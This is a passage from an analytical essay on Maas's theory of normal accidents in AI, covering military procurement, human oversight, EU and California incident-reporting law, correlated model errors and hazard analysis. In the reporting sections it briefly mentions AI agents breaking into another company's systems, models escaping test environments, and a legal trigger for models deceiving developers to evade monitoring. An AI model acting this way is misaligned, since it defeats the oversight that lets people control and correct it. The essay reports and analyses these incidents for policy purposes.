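Ding quotes Maas's prediction that normal accidents will be "particularly acute in military AI applications", but thinks that Perrow's theory and its rival, high-reliability theory, both concentrate too much on what happens once a system is in service. By then, Ding argues, procurement officials and contractors have made most of the decisions that matter for safety.

His explanation is the "waterfall" method of developing software. The buyer fixes the requirements, and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in that order. Soldiers and sailors first try the system near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. As a result, confusing controls and known defects remain, and developers miss dangers that an experienced user would have spotted.

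Ding finds all this in Patriot. He accepts that the false tracks behind the F/A-18 shootdown were hard to predict and fit Perrow's theory, but they played no part in the Tornado or F-16 incidents. Operational testing had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and nobody had corrected the problem. The friend-or-foe equipment had performed badly in many training exercises. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that it "remains puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. A member of the later investigation said the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

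To test the theory, Ding wrote down what each of the three theories predicts about who made the important decisions, when, and what set off the accident. He then traced four cases through declassified documents, old discussions among computer specialists, and interviews with people who had built or tested the systems. Besides Patriot, he studied the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, and the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit a tanker in 2017. The Vincennes crew reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. Years earlier, an engineer with combat experience had argued for a display that would show changes in altitude directly, but his managers had turned him down. In the fourth case, a success, Air Force programmers who worked closely with users repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours during the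 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

Ding deliberately chose accidents that other scholars treat as typical of the rival theories, which makes the test harder to pass. Still, the sample is small and entirely American, as Ding acknowledges, and several causes overlap in every case. All three accidents involved waterfall development, but that was the military's usual method, so it must also have produced many systems that had no serious accidents. Without those systems for comparison, the cases can show how late feedback contributes to an accident but not how much it raises the risk. The Kabul tool ran for 17 days and guided no weapons.

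The disagreement with Maas also depends on whether the individual faults must be unforeseen, or only their combination. Each weakness behind the Tornado's loss was known to somebody, as was the faulty relief valve at Three Mile Island. A defender of Perrow can reply that the crew died only because the weaknesses combined in a particular way. But this reply would protect the theory from almost any evidence of neglect, and repairing any one of the known defects might have saved the aircraft. Ding does not reject Perrow, and suggests that poor procurement may be why armed forces end up with such complex and tightly coupled systems. For AI, his findings apply most directly to weapons bought in the same way, since a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks in response to users has different problems.

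### Is human control enough?

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, Maas (2019) drew three lessons from the history of nuclear weapons. Maas was fairly hopeful that shared norms could slow the spread of military AI and that communities of experts could help bring about agreements. But Maas also argued that many military uses of AI will remain susceptible to normal accidents, so promises of "meaningful human control" are "largely inadequate".

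Some states had endorsed that idea during several years of UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, but UNIDIR noted in 2016 that states had neither tightly defined it nor generally agreed on it. Hawley had watched a similar requirement, "positive human control", in air defence for about twenty years. He found that it had little effect, because officials would declare it met as long as there was "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Human judgement may have prevented a nuclear war in Petrov's case, but he had a reason to doubt the machine that came from outside it. The people who attacked the Tornado had a minute to decide and only a screen to go on.

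Dietterich argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as a high reliability organisation, which includes practising for surprises and letting anyone halt operations. He says an organisation that cannot do this should not use the technology. He cites Scharre's account of how the US Navy adopted such practices on ships like the Vincennes after the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

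Ding doubts that this would have saved the Tornado, since even an experienced crew would have had little time and little information to overrule the computer. He also points out that many of the military operations studied in the high-reliability research, such as flying aircraft outside combat, protected safety from competing priorities. Maas's third and fourth features describe organisations without that protection. Dietterich's rule against deployment would deal with the problem if organisations followed it, but a military that fears falling behind has a strong motive to judge itself reliable enough.

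## What Maas asks of regulators and how the proposals have fared

Maas warns that nobody has a clear-cut way to prevent normal accidents, then gives regulators six proposals in a single paragraph. One ground for optimism is that AI systems are easier to reconfigure than nuclear power plants. Maas doesn't say which feature of AI each proposal should counter, so the middle column of this table is an inference from the rest of his argument.

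| Proposal | Feature it targets | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't rely on a human in the loop alone | Speed, opacity and automation bias | The EU will require trained overseers for high-risk systems, but not before December 2027 |
| Reduce coupling or opacity | Tight coupling and opacity | Stock exchanges add slack by rule, but AI law has no general equivalent |
| Limit autonomy or speed outside intended settings | Tight coupling | Advisers in California have proposed emergency shutdown powers, which are not law |
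| Reward safety and share incident reports | Conflicting goals and competition | The EU and three US states have passed reporting laws, but the EU's and California's leave out most near misses |
| Keep deployed systems diverse | Errors that hit many similar systems at once | Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires it, and different models share many errors |
| Fund research on explanation and safety | Opacity | The field has grown large, but no method fully explains how a large model reaches its output |

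Some of these laws resemble what Maas proposed, but that doesn't show that he influenced them. Senator Scott Wiener's press release about the California bill, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), credits a working group that the state's governor had convened.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* by Gabriel and colleagues (2024) draws more clearly on Maas. Its chapter on safety cites him for the causes of normal accidents in AI and treats those causes as "levers" for policy. It recommends interpretable models to counter opacity. It also recommends limits on how fast AI systems interact, how much they do on their own, and how deeply society builds them into important functions, all to counter speed. Its other recommendations are clear, enforced limits on where a system may operate, and better training for developers, with organisations sharing their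 safety expertise. The chapter names racing between developers as a cause but offers no direct remedy, and it leaves out diversity. Like Maas, Gabriel and colleagues derive their list from the theory and do not test whether any of the levers reduces accidents.

### People as a safeguard

Maas warns that a human in the loop, without broader measures, at best provides somebody to take the blame and at worst creates new ways for errors to enter. Maas calls that person a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can likewise absorb the blame and protect the technology, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

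Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, see a moral crumple zone in the Uber crash of 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge the company. The driver was at fault for looking at her phone, but Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the federal crash investigators also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and inadequate measures against complacency. Complacency is predictable in this job. Kroll and colleagues call human backups "generally ineffective" because people who are not actively in control relax and lose track of the situation.

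More time does not necessarily help. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the most experienced 46 percent. The sample was small and the researchers planted the errors, so these are not rates for everyday practice. But the radiologists were trained specialists who did not face a missile crew's one-minute deadline, and most of them still followed the incorrect suggestions.

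The EU's AI Act requires more than the presence of a human overseer. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

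This is closer to what Maas wanted than a requirement for human approval alone, but the Act doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. A company could train its staff about automation bias, document the training and still have staff who approve nearly everything. Dobbe cites a warning from Amba Kak and Ben Green that such rules may "rubber stamp" harmful systems while frontline staff take the blame.

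Nobody can yet judge the rules by their results. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. EU lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They left the oversight duties for the listed uses unchanged, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

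### What companies must report

The Act will also make developers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of infrastructure. The duty doesn't cover near misses. In practice it won't take effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems do, but a separate duty to report serious incidents has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

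California's law, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of the largest models. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

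- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

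Only the last of these can be a near miss, and the gap soon mattered. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold.

This was the sort of warning Maas wanted regulators to learn from. In August, OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In November, an official report recommended wider incident reporting. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Warning shots were more common than Maas had feared, but the law did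 not require developers to report those below its threshold.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Two bills that have not become law would go further. The federal FRONTIER Act would set a 72-hour deadline. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July 2026 version, three of the bill's four triggers for a report require no harm, nearly the reverse of California's law, where most triggers require it. The other bill, described by PYMNTS, has a seven-day deadline and would cover a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

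A wider definition would not guarantee useful reports. Firms have commercial reasons to stay quiet, and Dobbe adds that staff ignore reporting systems that are confusing, never lead to follow-up, or might get them or a colleague into trouble. California's portal takes confidential reports from the public as well as from developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Confidentiality may ease the fear of trouble, but it does not ensure follow-up. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also lists the difficulty of encouraging disclosure, late detection, and response capacity that "exists on paper only" among its main findings.

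### Different models, same mistakes

Maas wants regulators to promote a variety of AI architectures so that one error does not make every system fail at once, as can happen when trading programs all react to the same signal. This works only if different models make different mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on about 99.6 percent of questions.

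*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency beyond a single legal system. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same developer or with the same architecture, which supports Maas's proposal. But they were also more alike among the more accurate models, so a regulator who made companies buy from different suppliers might gain less protection as the models improved.

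Some of the agreement between models may be harmless. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same wrong answer, in some cases because the test was faulty. Exam questions are also indirect evidence of how AI systems would behave in a market or a power grid. They are more relevant to the worry that a model used to check another may have learned the same mistakes.

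Using unlike models in a network would probably also increase what Perrow called complexity, since engineers would have more kinds of interaction to understand. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues similarly that decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex.

### Trading halts as added slack

Trading halts in stock markets are one way to reduce coupling. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20 percent rule applies. The steepest part of the 2010 futures crash took four and a half minutes, less than a third as long as one of these halts. Traders can use the time to find out whether the news is real, correct faulty programs and bring back buyers.

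The 7 percent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. These halts show that the mechanism can stop a fall and restart the market, but not how far prices would have fallen without it.

Halts can also go wrong. After the 2010 crash, American regulators added five-minute pauses for individual securities. On 24 August 2015 these pauses interrupted trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that hold many shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when they couldn't get reliable prices for the shares inside it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused the whole market for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 percent fall. The thresholds were so close together that investors had a reason to sell before the market shut. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the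 regulator then suspended the rule.

The design of the slack therefore matters as much as its presence, and exchanges have advantages that most AI regulators lack. They have a price to watch, they can stop everyone at once, and a paused market is reasonably safe. An AI agent that makes payments could have a similar limit on spending per hour, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop. The November proposals in the Governor of California's announcement would let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, under containment protocols that companies would prepare beforehand. The state would have to allow for whatever depends on the model, because if thousands of other programs relied on it, a sudden shutdown could spread disruption through them, much as the withdrawal of trading firms spread disruption through markets in 2010.

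### Precaution and its costs

Maas suggests that regulators could justify many of these measures by the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle suits normal accidents because nobody can predict the particular interaction that will cause one, and regulators can get good accident statistics only after accidents have happened.

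The usual objection is that precautions carry risks too. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. Slowing down software that blocks cyberattacks makes the software easier to supervise but gives attackers more time. Maas's argument that safety devices can cause accidents supplies another example, since a consistent principle would demand caution about adding them. The Rio version avoids the contradiction by asking for cost-effective measures, but someone must still estimate the costs and benefits despite the uncertainty.

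There is a similar dispute in AI policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer policies that help society withstand failures, and warn that drastic controls could make things worse. (They use "normal" to mean ordinary, not in Perrow's sense.) Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent amendment only provided more time. Kolt (2024) worries about the opposite mistake, that regulators who focus on immediate risks will neglect large and unlikely ones, and proposes five principles of "algorithmic preparedness".

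In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the choice of when to regulate an evidence dilemma, because early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. They think SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. This makes incident reports a fairly light precaution, but they can only produce that evidence if the law covers the incidents that matter.

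Perrow went much further than Maas. In the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*, he compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with how hard it would be to do without it. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted marine transport and recombinant DNA technology, and tolerated but improved chemical plants, aviation, mining, cars and fossil-fuel power stations. The objection to precaution applies here too, because a country that replaced its reactors with coal plants would avoid meltdowns but have dirtier air every day.

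Maas proposes limiting some uses of AI but does not propose abandoning any. This is a gap, because if some accidents are inevitable and potentially catastrophic, regulators need to know when the benefits of a use no longer justify the risk. Perrow's method at least addresses that question. It could not give one answer for AI as a whole, since sentencing software and autonomous weapons differ in both their potential for catastrophe and how much would be lost by giving them up.

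### Hazard analysis and design controls

System safety offers a way to decide case by case. Dobbe adapts it to AI from the work of Nancy Leveson, a critic of Perrow. In system safety, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident under the worst conditions. Analysts identify these states, which the system must never enter, and turn each into a constraint on its design or operation. They then assign each constraint to someone with the power to enforce it, and use audits, investigations and reports to check that it still holds.

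In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, for example, investigators found that Autopilot was not designed to recognise a truck crossing its path, and that it allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. Telling drivers to stay alert makes the person least able to ensure safety responsible for it. Dobbe suggests either enabling the system to detect such predictable hazards or confining it to situations where its errors can't be dangerous. The second option is Maas's proposal to limit autonomy outside intended settings, plus a method for finding the limit.

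The method also covers slow harms that Perrow's theory fits poorly. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring system. Dobbe analyses the case with four conditions for safe control: a goal that includes safety constraints, the ability to act on the situation, the ability to observe it, and an adequate model of it. The system could act, but it used illegitimate inputs, took no account of what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguard against wrongful accusations. Dobbe argues that analysing these consequences would have led to constraints such as a proper right of appeal.

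A constraint can work even if nobody predicted the failure that would breach it. If a car can't use its autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, it doesn't matter whether glare, a broken sensor or a software error would have hidden the truck. A defender of Perrow could reply, and would be partly right, that analysts can only list the hazards they think of, while normal accidents come from interactions nobody imagined. Kroll and colleagues reject the view that disasters are unforeseeable freak events, and argue that people usually knew of the dangers but organisations failed to act.

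They therefore look for ways to make organisations act. One model is the "error budget" that large internet companies use to keep their services running. A service with a target of 99.9 percent availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, engineers can hold back new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can overrule them, but only through a deliberately burdensome process that includes a written review. This rewards safety as Maas wanted, because management accepts the limit before it knows which product the limit will delay. But downtime costs the company money, whereas an AI accident may mostly hurt other people. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a firm's own interests, outside pressure, such as regulation, is needed.

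Evidence that AI developers use these methods is thin. Gabriel and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues, which found that hazard analysis could help in principle but left unclear whether anyone was using it. Dobbe concedes that the flexibility of AI makes good constraints hard to write, but suggests that trying to write them may still show when it is better not to use an AI system at all.
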